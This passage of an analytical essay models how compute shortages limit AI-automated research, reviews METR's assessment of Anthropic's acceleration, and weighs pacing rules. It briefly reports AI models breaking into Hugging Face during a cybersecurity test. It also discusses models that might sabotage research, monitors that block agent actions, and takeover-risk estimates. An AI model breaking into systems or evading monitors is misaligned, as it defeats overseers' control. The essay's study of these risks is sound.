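Both inputs start at 1, so the speed also starts at 1. The exponents determine how much each input contributes. With an exponent of 0.5 (a square root), quadrupling labour alone would double the speed, and an exponent of 0.55 raises it slightly more. Because the two exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the speed.

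Now give the laboratory ten times the labour and no more chips:

10^0.55 × 1^0.45 = 3.5

With ten times the labour and the same chips, research goes only 3.5 times as fast, because ten times as many ideas have to share those chips. Under this relationship, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, every doubling of labour makes research 46 percent faster. Research speed therefore has no upper limit, even if the laboratory never buys another chip.

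Labour here means how fast everyone works. Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making all the staff ten times as fast is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, because the larger staff would have to coordinate. A million copies of a mediocre AI researcher are therefore worth less than a million times as much as one copy.

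He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and he is unsure of the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. Ten times the labour would make research 5 times as fast with the first pair and twice as fast with the second.

Faster research also speeds up AI progress by less than the formula gives, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of it to algorithms and one-third to training compute. Four times the labour makes research 2.15 times as fast, so AI progress as a whole goes

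(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 = 1.75 times as fast

Doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

### If labour and compute substitute poorly

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 55 days of people's work and 45 days of waiting for experiments, with no overlap. Ten times the labour would cut the work to 5.5 days but leave the waiting unchanged, so the project would take 50.5 days, about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would still have to wait 45 days, so no amount of labour could make the project more than about 2.2 times as fast.

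This is a special case of what economists call a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1, the function reproduces the 100-day project. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches Greenblatt's formula, in which researchers use their extra time to redesign the experiments, so the 45 days shrink too. When ρ is far below −1, the scarcer input almost entirely determines the result.

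Losing compute slows research much more when labour is a poor substitute for it. If the laboratory loses half its research compute after its labour has grown tenfold, Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5 × 0.73, or 2.6 times the original speed. In the 100-day project, however, the experiments now take 90 days and the labour 5.5, so the speed falls to 1.05 times the original. The shortage cancels nearly all the benefit of the AI researchers.

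Small differences in ρ matter little at first and a great deal later:

| Labour, with compute fixed | Greenblatt's formula | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 54 | 2.2 |

A laboratory with ten times the labour could hardly tell from its own progress whether ρ was 0 or −0.2, even though only −0.2 implies a ceiling.

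### Attempts to measure substitution

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily compute can replace workers by looking at what companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, companies buy a lot more compute per worker if they can easily replace people with chips, but barely change the mix if they need the two in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. It is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and 0.5 for the 100-day project. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

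Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. Counting research compute in the ordinary way gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. With the weights used above, ten times the labour would then make research about 5 times as fast. The elasticity was about zero when compute was measured by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of a frontier model, in which case ten times the labour would not make research any faster.

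The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment on the scale of the largest training run. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much. A company that responds by buying more compute per researcher looks flexible by the first measure, but by the second it is spending more and more to run roughly the same number of experiments per researcher.

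Both ways of counting are reasonable, since some ideas need testing at full scale and others don't. The data are too limited to show which is better. They cover only four companies, whose true costs are hard to observe because staff take much of their pay in shares and chips come through partnerships with investors. Labour and compute have also mostly grown together, so the data show little about what happens when labour suddenly grows much faster than compute.

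Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that spends sensibly would divide its research budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, reports that Epoch's estimates put staff costs below research compute costs, which would make labour's exponent less than 0.5. This is some evidence that compute matters more than Greenblatt's central guess allows, though it doesn't help estimate ρ.

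### Could AI improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

If AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who can then find still better algorithms. Scarce chips may give safety work little extra time if this loop can keep accelerating without new hardware.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles research labour. Under Greenblatt's formula, research then goes 46 percent faster. But the easiest ideas get used up first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. The doublings speed up if this increase is below 46 percent, but if it is above 46 percent, they slow down and the feedback loop fades.

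The loop fades sooner when labour is a poor substitute for compute. With ρ at −1, a laboratory that has already increased its labour tenfold gains only 6 percent from doubling it. With ρ at −0.2, the same doubling gains 34 percent, and the gain falls to 17 percent once labour has grown a thousandfold. Progress could therefore speed up a great deal before scarce compute slowed it down.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that something like this last case is likely. He put ρ between −0.2 and 0, and expected compute to hold back a software-driven explosion only in its later stages. Economists' much lower estimates come mostly from ordinary industries and modest changes in inputs, and he doubts they carry over to AI research. Besides adding labour, smarter researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from each. Developers also have several ways to improve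 a model, and only one of them has to work without much extra compute.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests on such models, and each doubling of software efficiency then expands both inputs. Whitfill and Wu's two measures matter most here. If researchers need to test ideas on runs as large as the final one, a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of tests, however good the algorithms are.

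Recent history partly supports Davidson. By Epoch's figures, the compute used in frontier training runs grew fivefold a year while the world's total compute grew 2.5-fold, so the number of frontier-sized runs that all the world's chips could carry out roughly halved each year, yet progress did not slow. However, the leading companies' own compute grew faster than the world's, so their researchers may never have faced that decline.

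A better argument against Davidson is that intelligence can't extract information an experiment doesn't contain. A brilliant researcher may need only three tests where an average one needs ten, but she still has to run those three, and methods that work only at large scale are especially hard to predict. Millions of AI researchers could also quickly exhaust the approaches that need little compute, though neither side has shown when that would happen. Davidson's conclusion that compute wouldn't prevent several years' worth of progress in one year seems more likely than not. Predicting growth of a hundredfold or more on a fixed supply of chips, however, requires extrapolating a formula well beyond the range its author trusts.

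### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best evidence about what happens when AI labour expands quickly inside a real company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

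Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to keep out details that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible reason, but the cuts leave outsiders with the conclusions and only the weaker part of the evidence.

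The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

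Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The choice of models also affects how progress appears over time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos was released. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend.

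METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) had earlier thought that AI's help was probably too small to explain the acceleration, and considered training compute as another possible cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

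Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

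METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check the finding most relevant to whether scarce compute will buy time.

### How fast are the researchers?

A doubling of the overall pace of progress implies that researchers have sped up much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more. If better algorithms are only one source of progress, they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates that labour has grown perhaps 10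 times, equivalent to Anthropic's researchers doing ten days of work each day.

Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double progress differ widely:

| Source | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 |
| Greenblatt | about 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Greenblatt | about 8 |
| Cotra | perhaps 10 |
| Anthropic, when it introduced Mythos Preview | about 40 |

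Kwa (2026) of METR estimates the effect on research and development, and his figure matches what Greenblatt's formula gives for research alone. Anthropic said that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, which its staff had put at fourfold, so its figure is about 40. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute, that corresponds to a ρ of around −0.8, a severe shortage of compute. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure at the time, and within the year METR found progress running at about twice the old pace.

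He was also wrong in the other direction. He guessed that Mythos made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast, which by his formula would speed up overall progress by 18 percent. He expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 3.9 times as fast and overall progress nearly 3 times as fast, well above METR's 1.9. Either the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or new ideas have become harder to find, or labour and compute substitute for each other less well than Greenblatt assumes. The last could explain the whole gap if ρ were about −0.7. Overestimation is the simplest explanation, because people are poor judges of their own productivity, but these figures don't rule out a serious compute bottleneck.

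### How much of the speed-up came from compute?

Tadepalli argues that METR overstated AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment they could run becomes more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute. If each additional chip-hour costs the same, the best response to doubling research labour is to double research compute too.

Under Greenblatt's formula, research then goes twice as fast. Labour alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, and compute alone 1.37 times. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from labour and 45 percent from compute. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, with 20 percent for everything else.

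METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer Tadepalli's point, which is about compute for experiments. The interviews support him. One Anthropic researcher said that only ideas and compute held them back now, no longer code, and another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Tadepalli also has a less comforting explanation for why METR saw no shortage of experiment compute ahead, which is that Anthropic can keep buying more.

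The weak point is the assumption that compute always costs the same. In 2026 the next chip is expensive, and a company may have to divert it from serving paying customers. Tadepalli accepts this, but calculates that AI would get 80 percent of the credit only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. A company that doubled its research labour would then add only about 23 percent more research compute. Such a small increase is hard to believe when Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, although we can't tell from the total how much went to experiments.

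The two accounts may partly concern different questions. Without AI researchers, the extra chips would have had fewer ideas to test, so METR could fairly attribute their effect to AI. But anyone who wants to slow progress should care more about what would happen without the chips. Suppose research labour and research compute each rose about 2.35-fold, enough to produce METR's 1.9-fold pace. If Anthropic had instead kept research compute on its old path, Greenblatt's formula would put overall progress at 1.4 times the earlier pace, so more than half of the acceleration would have disappeared.

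Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration also depends on what caused the speedup. As Cotra describes the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right, a company could reach the same dangerous pace while attributing much of it to chips, which is a reason to watch the pace more closely than its cause.

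### Small training runs, large research budgets

In December 2026, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most 2026 Claude models were trained with under 1e26 operations, at most five times the compute used for GPT-4 in 2023, an increase that would take only one year at the industry's usual rate of growth. Together, these points seem to weaken the case that scarce compute buys time.

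But the training run is a small part of the compute bill. At 40 percent of its top speed, an H100 would need about 69 million hours to perform 1e26 operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs around $140 million. If even 25 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, that share would have paid for 18 such runs. Those experiments are largely why final runs are cheap, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

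His claim about algorithms is credible, since he can see figures that outsiders can't, but it is broad. Epoch AI warns that changing the assumptions behind some estimates of algorithmic progress can move them by almost a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may be better data. Producing and testing better data also takes compute. Training runs may not stay small either. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January will take about 1.5e27 operations.

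If algorithms account for more than Greenblatt's two-thirds of progress, faster research has a larger effect. If they account for nine-tenths, ten times the labour would speed up overall progress 3.3-fold instead of 2.7-fold. A shortage of chips for the biggest training runs would then slow developers only a little, but a shortage of chips for experiments would slow them more than the earlier examples suggest.

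### When the researchers run on chips

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need AI chips to think. Once they supply most of the labour, a laboratory that loses half its chips loses half its AI workers as well as half its experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, research then runs at half its previous speed, compared with 73 percent if only the experiments are halved. Over a year, that is a delay of six months instead of about three, before any catching up. Automation can therefore make a general chip shortage slow research more, even while it makes each chip far more productive.

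An AI lab can ease its compute shortage by improving its software. The world's capacity to run agents has been growing faster than its compute, so agents should keep needing less compute relative to experiments. Experiments would then account for more of the remaining shortage, and the lab can respond by moving chips to them from its agents or its customers.

Scarce compute probably already slows AI research substantially, and is likely to keep doing so after AI does most of the work. It slows the acceleration without stopping it, and only while companies can't get all the chips they want. The clearest sign that compute had stopped mattering would be a laboratory's models continuing to improve at the faster pace for several months while its research compute stayed flat. Outsiders may be able to look for this, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside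 frontier labs* includes how the company divides its compute, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside.

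## What extra time is worth to safety work

A bottleneck makes dangerous capabilities arrive later, which helps only if people are better prepared by then. The argument for welcoming the delay makes four claims:

1. Some safety work needs steps that nobody can hurry.
2. The bottleneck slows dangerous capabilities more than it slows safety work.
3. The extra time comes when people can use it.
4. Developers and governments do use it.

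### Work that nobody can hurry

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has listed what he would do with slower AI development (reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). He wants much better interpretability, stronger controls on AI agents, detailed investigations of individual incidents, ways to govern superintelligence, and experienced outside auditors. He would also put "tons of effort" into automating alignment research.

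More funding can't make a team experienced quickly. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a team that did ten of these in a row would need more than two years. Ten teams could do one each in eleven weeks, but none would have learned from the others.

Laws are slow too. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. In four years, AI models have gone from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code. Companies acting without governments aren't especially fast either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would then have to write standards and learn to check them.

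Some failures also take time to discover. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until then, nobody had noticed that OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board. Better monitoring might have found this in a week, so part of the delay was avoidable.

Technical research is easier to speed up. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, Claude completed an open-ended safety research project by itself in April 2026, proposing hypotheses and running the experiments. The report also describes a test in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers to confirm the results. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

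People still have to judge what AI produces, and few are available to do it. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer review and sends roughly 50 of them to a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Extra time therefore helps most with laws, audits and human judgement, and less with experiments that AI can increasingly run by itself.

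### When the bottleneck slows safety work too

Suppose a bottleneck cuts capability progress to a fraction r of its normal speed and safety work to a fraction s. A capability that was K months away now takes K ÷ r months to arrive, so the amount of safety work people finish before it arrives changes by a factor of

s ÷ r

If capability progress and safety work both run at half speed, the capability takes twice as long to arrive, but people will have done the same amount of safety work by then as they would have otherwise (a factor of 1). If safety work continues at full speed, they will have done twice as much.

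Scarce compute falls in between. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that loses half its research compute does capabilities research at 73 percent of its former speed. Safety research that relied on compute just as heavily would slow by the same amount, so the delay would allow no extra safety work. But Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. If compute's exponent in safety research were 0.2 (an illustrative figure) instead of the formula's 0.45, safety research would run at 87 percent of its former speed, and people would finish 19 percent more of it before the capability arrived.

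That gain shrinks from 19 percent to 4 if the company protects its capabilities work and cuts the safety team's compute to a quarter. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or to run better monitors on working agents. Safety research also needs more chips as AI takes over more of it. Legislators and auditors need hardly any chips, so they get nearly the full benefit of a chip shortage.

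Unreliable agents hold back both safety and capabilities research, since automated researchers in either field have to keep track of long tasks. Capabilities research probably loses more, because agents are most useful where a program can check the result, and that is more often possible in capabilities work. Unreliability also reduces risk directly, because an agent that loses its way on long tasks will be bad at carrying out a long, hidden plan.

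The lack of trustworthy feedback on work that no program can check is the worst bottleneck for safety, because honesty is much harder to measure than loss. If this bottleneck slows safety work more than capabilities, s ÷ r is below 1, and people will do less safety work before a dangerous capability arrives than they would have without the bottleneck. A reliable way to score judgement might therefore be worth having even though it would also speed up capabilities.

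The lack of continual learning does safety research little harm, because researchers can use notes and long contexts as substitutes. It mainly helps by making models easier to test. Their weights are frozen, so the weights that evaluators examined in June are the same in December, and the test results stay valid. This bottleneck adds little time for safety work, because it barely slows AI research today. Without continual learning, researchers also can't yet study how a model's aims might shift as it learns.

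### Early time or late time

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that an extra month late in AI development is worth more than an extra month now. The models will be more dangerous by then, so going too fast will do more harm. They will also be more useful, because researchers will be able to study the kind of system they are worried about and use it for alignment and governance work. If AI made safety researchers five times as productive, one late month would be worth five early ones for any work that AI can speed up.

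Computer security gives a small example of this. Defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The models of 2023 would have been little help in finding them. But safety researchers would be relying on models whose loyalty they had not yet established. The AI Futures Project itself worries about models that can sabotage AI research or give the next model their own aims.

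The group also argues for starting a slowdown early. A slowdown planned for later may never happen, because the government could change its mind or people might not all agree that AI has automated programming until it has passed more dangerous milestones. An early slowdown sets a precedent and gives officials and companies practice. It also gives companies time to improve their security, which is currently far too weak to stop a foreign state's spies.

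Early rules can easily address the wrong risks, though. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Extra time early on seems best used for preparations that help whatever the danger turns out to be, such as disclosure laws, better security and more trained auditors.

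Bottlenecks also differ in when they provide extra time. Agents' unreliability delays the point at which AI can do research by itself but stops being a bottleneck after that, so all the extra time it provides comes early. A chip shortage keeps slowing research after AI has taken over the work, so it also provides some extra time later.

The choice between early and late may soon stop mattering. In August, the AI Futures Project's members gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of programming, and they disagreed about how much an immediate, sharp slowdown would help. By November, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should begin "as soon as possible". That month, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already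 met it. Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and if that is roughly right, the late period has begun.

### The 75 percent and 40 percent figures

The AI Futures Project uses an example to show what regulation might achieve. It supposes that at full speed, 18 months would pass between the automation of programming and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It puts the chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people in that time at 75 percent. Regulation that forced companies to keep their risk below a set level might lower that chance to around 40 percent.

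The group assumes these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. It calculates that, with three frontier companies, 40 percent is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what has to change for a delay to help. If each of three companies has the same independent chance m of causing a takeover each month, the chance of getting through n months without a takeover is (1 − m)^(3n).

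| Case | Months | Monthly risk per company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Regulation, no delay | 18 | 0.9% | 40% |
| Regulation, one-year delay | 30 | 0.6% | 40% |
| One-year delay, monthly risk unchanged | 30 | 2.5% | 90% |

If companies took a year longer and were no more careful in any given month, the total risk would rise from 75 to 90 percent. That figure is too high, because the danger probably depends more on how capable the models are than on how long companies run them, and slower progress means more months with weaker models. If the danger depended only on capability, a delay by itself would leave the total at 75 percent. Either way, a delay lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to reduce it.

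*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both effects in an economic model. A company divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each capability level for longer. In the main case, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying capabilities. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

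The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities improved on these results by no more than one percentage point. This is weak evidence against the view that time is the scarce resource, because the model limits how long any capability may be delayed, and its safety gains come from research compute, whereas laws and audits take calendar time. Nobody knows how much a given amount of safety compute reduces the danger.

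### What companies and governments do with the time

In September 2026 Anthropic published how it divided its compute during one week in July. IT之家 reports that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research. The share was about 12 percent when counting only the research and development done with AI.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that the boundary between capabilities and safety work is too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and that companies under a limit would have a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities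 work pass as safety. Under rules this cautious, a low safety share partly reflects how the work is classified.

Even so, the 6 percent figure suggests that a delay achieves little if a company changes nothing else. At that share, a year's delay gives safety research about 22 days' worth of the company's total research compute. The company could provide the same amount without any delay by raising the share to 12 percent for a year. A delay could also leave safety teams with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to You. If a bottleneck stopped that growth for a year, the safety teams would need a 24 percent share to get what 6 percent would have given them.

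There isn't much evidence about how companies have used past delays. The best example is Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, because the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safeguards. Over six weeks, 100 people do nearly twelve person-years of work, though engineers who have just left pretraining will spend some of that time learning the new job. In August OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, locked the model down and took extra precautions. But thezvi notes that OpenAI wasn't interested in an extended pause and that CEO Sam Altman still meant to push for a release soon.

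Shortages that companies did not choose have been even less useful. Memory has been scarce since 2025, and AI companies have responded by offering to pay for new factories and bidding for more chips. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled during the shortage. There is no sign that any company used the shortage to let its safety teams catch up.

So far, governments have mostly used their time to require disclosure. California and New York passed transparency laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and worries that current measures are at least a year behind the technology. He says most policymakers were hard to persuade while AI looked like another consumer product, and that the evidence of its power became undeniable only in 2026, above all when Mythos Preview demonstrated its cybersecurity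 capabilities. Delaying AI by a year wouldn't necessarily let regulation catch up, because to the extent that governments act only on capabilities they can see, they would also act later.

Larsen and Dean think the year their compute cap would add is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up more durable controls. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss, which Kaplan also discusses, avoid wasted time because they make further development conditional on safety work, which shortages of chips or electricity do not.

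### What delay costs

AI already does some good in medicine. Claude has designed small proteins that bind to a chosen target. This early step in making a drug usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write situation reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day.

Delaying only the next models would let people keep these benefits, but they would have to wait for whatever better models could add. Amodei expects medicine to be AI's greatest humanitarian benefit. He also points out that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that without reform, the number of AI-designed candidates will overload the system. Getting a better model six months later would do patients little harm where approval is the bottleneck, but some will die waiting if that model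 would have found the first treatment for their disease.

A delay also does more economic harm when it comes from scarcity than when it comes from a cap on research compute. A shortage of chips or electricity raises prices and limits use for today's customers, while a cap could leave more compute for them.

Delay might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial lead. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. The laboratories' commercial interest is a good reason for someone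 else to write the rules, but it doesn't make their warnings false. A memory shortage concentrates power even without rules, because companies that can sign long contracts get memory first.

Another objection is that people learn to make AI safe mainly by building and using it. This is partly true. In August 2026, Anthropic's live monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Each blocked action is a real example of something an agent tried to do, and researchers could not have invented them all in advance.

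But those examples came from models that already existed. If new models come later, companies can keep learning from the current ones and will have longer to study each, but they can't discover dangers that appear only in stronger models. The AI Futures Project replies that learning from failure doesn't work when a single failure could be irreversible. Most failures so far have been recoverable, however, and some were very informative. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in supervision that months of training had not revealed.

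## Limiting compute and capability by rule

The break-in at Hugging Face also helped make slowing AI down a mainstream proposal. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies released an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says the break-in was almost certainly the main catalyst. The signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Schulman, warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling when developers build models above a given level of capability.

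Many critics answered that the signatories could simply stop. The AI Daily Brief complained that people this senior could at least have proposed a date or draft criteria.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though progress would still seem fast. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Besides the six-week training delay, Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

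The AI Futures Project had already proposed four rules that a government could impose. Pachocki added a limit on pretraining loss, which companies could adopt on their own.

| Rule | What companies could still do | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Sell the use of existing models | That no compute goes into improving models |
| Compute floors | Serve customers, publish safety research and do a little capabilities research | How each company divides its compute |
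| Model-age rule | Do any research, but only with older AI models to help | Which models take part in research |
| Risk limit | Anything that keeps the assessed risk low enough | How dangerous the company's whole operation is |
| Loss limit | Anything except pretrain a model past the limit | How well new models predict a test text |

### A full pause

A pause would forbid any improvement in frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The public would keep access to today's models, the companies would keep their revenue, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge which research is dangerous.

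However, a rule this simple would also stop safety research that needs chips, because companies could use their compute only to serve customers. If safety research were exempt, inspectors would have to distinguish it from capabilities research after all. Engineers would also keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute, which would add to the overhang. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause today with very little preparation, but sees it as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

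### Floors on compute

The group's next proposal would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities.

The safety research has to be public because a regulator would struggle to tell it from capabilities research. Most projects are partly both, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and then have to give its rivals the results. It could keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's design, and its researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more.

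But publication could make safety research less useful, because companies might use outdated methods in their experiments to avoid revealing their best ones to rivals. The group would therefore start the safety floor at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

How much would the floors slow research? Larsen and Dean describe an example company that spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities and 19 percent on customers. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the company's effective share would fall from 66 percent to 10. If people did all the research, Greenblatt's formula gives

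(10 ÷ 66)^0.45 = 0.43

Research would then run at 43 percent of its former speed. If AI did all the research and its own compute shrank by the same proportion, research would run at 15 percent. For each year the floors lasted, research would fall seven to ten months behind. The total effect on capabilities would be larger, because final training runs would have to shrink too.

Under a fixed percentage, the compute used for capabilities can still grow. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, then after about 16 months 10 percent of the total would be as much compute as 66 percent was at the start. Research would still be much slower than without the rule, but might not be slow enough. The group therefore wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models regularly and adjust the floors to match.

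Customers would gain from the floors at first, because the example company would have 3.7 times as much compute to serve them at a time when AI companies ration heavy users' access. But the company might have to cut prices to sell all that compute, and investors would be paying for data centres whose best commercial use might have been training the next model.

### Rules on which models may do research

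A government could limit the help that researchers get from AI instead of limiting compute. Under the AI Futures Project's version of this rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, they could use only models that had finished training by early March. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 110 days, so the best permitted agents would manage tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest agents can. If horizons doubled every 196 days, the permitted agents would manage tasks more than a third as long.

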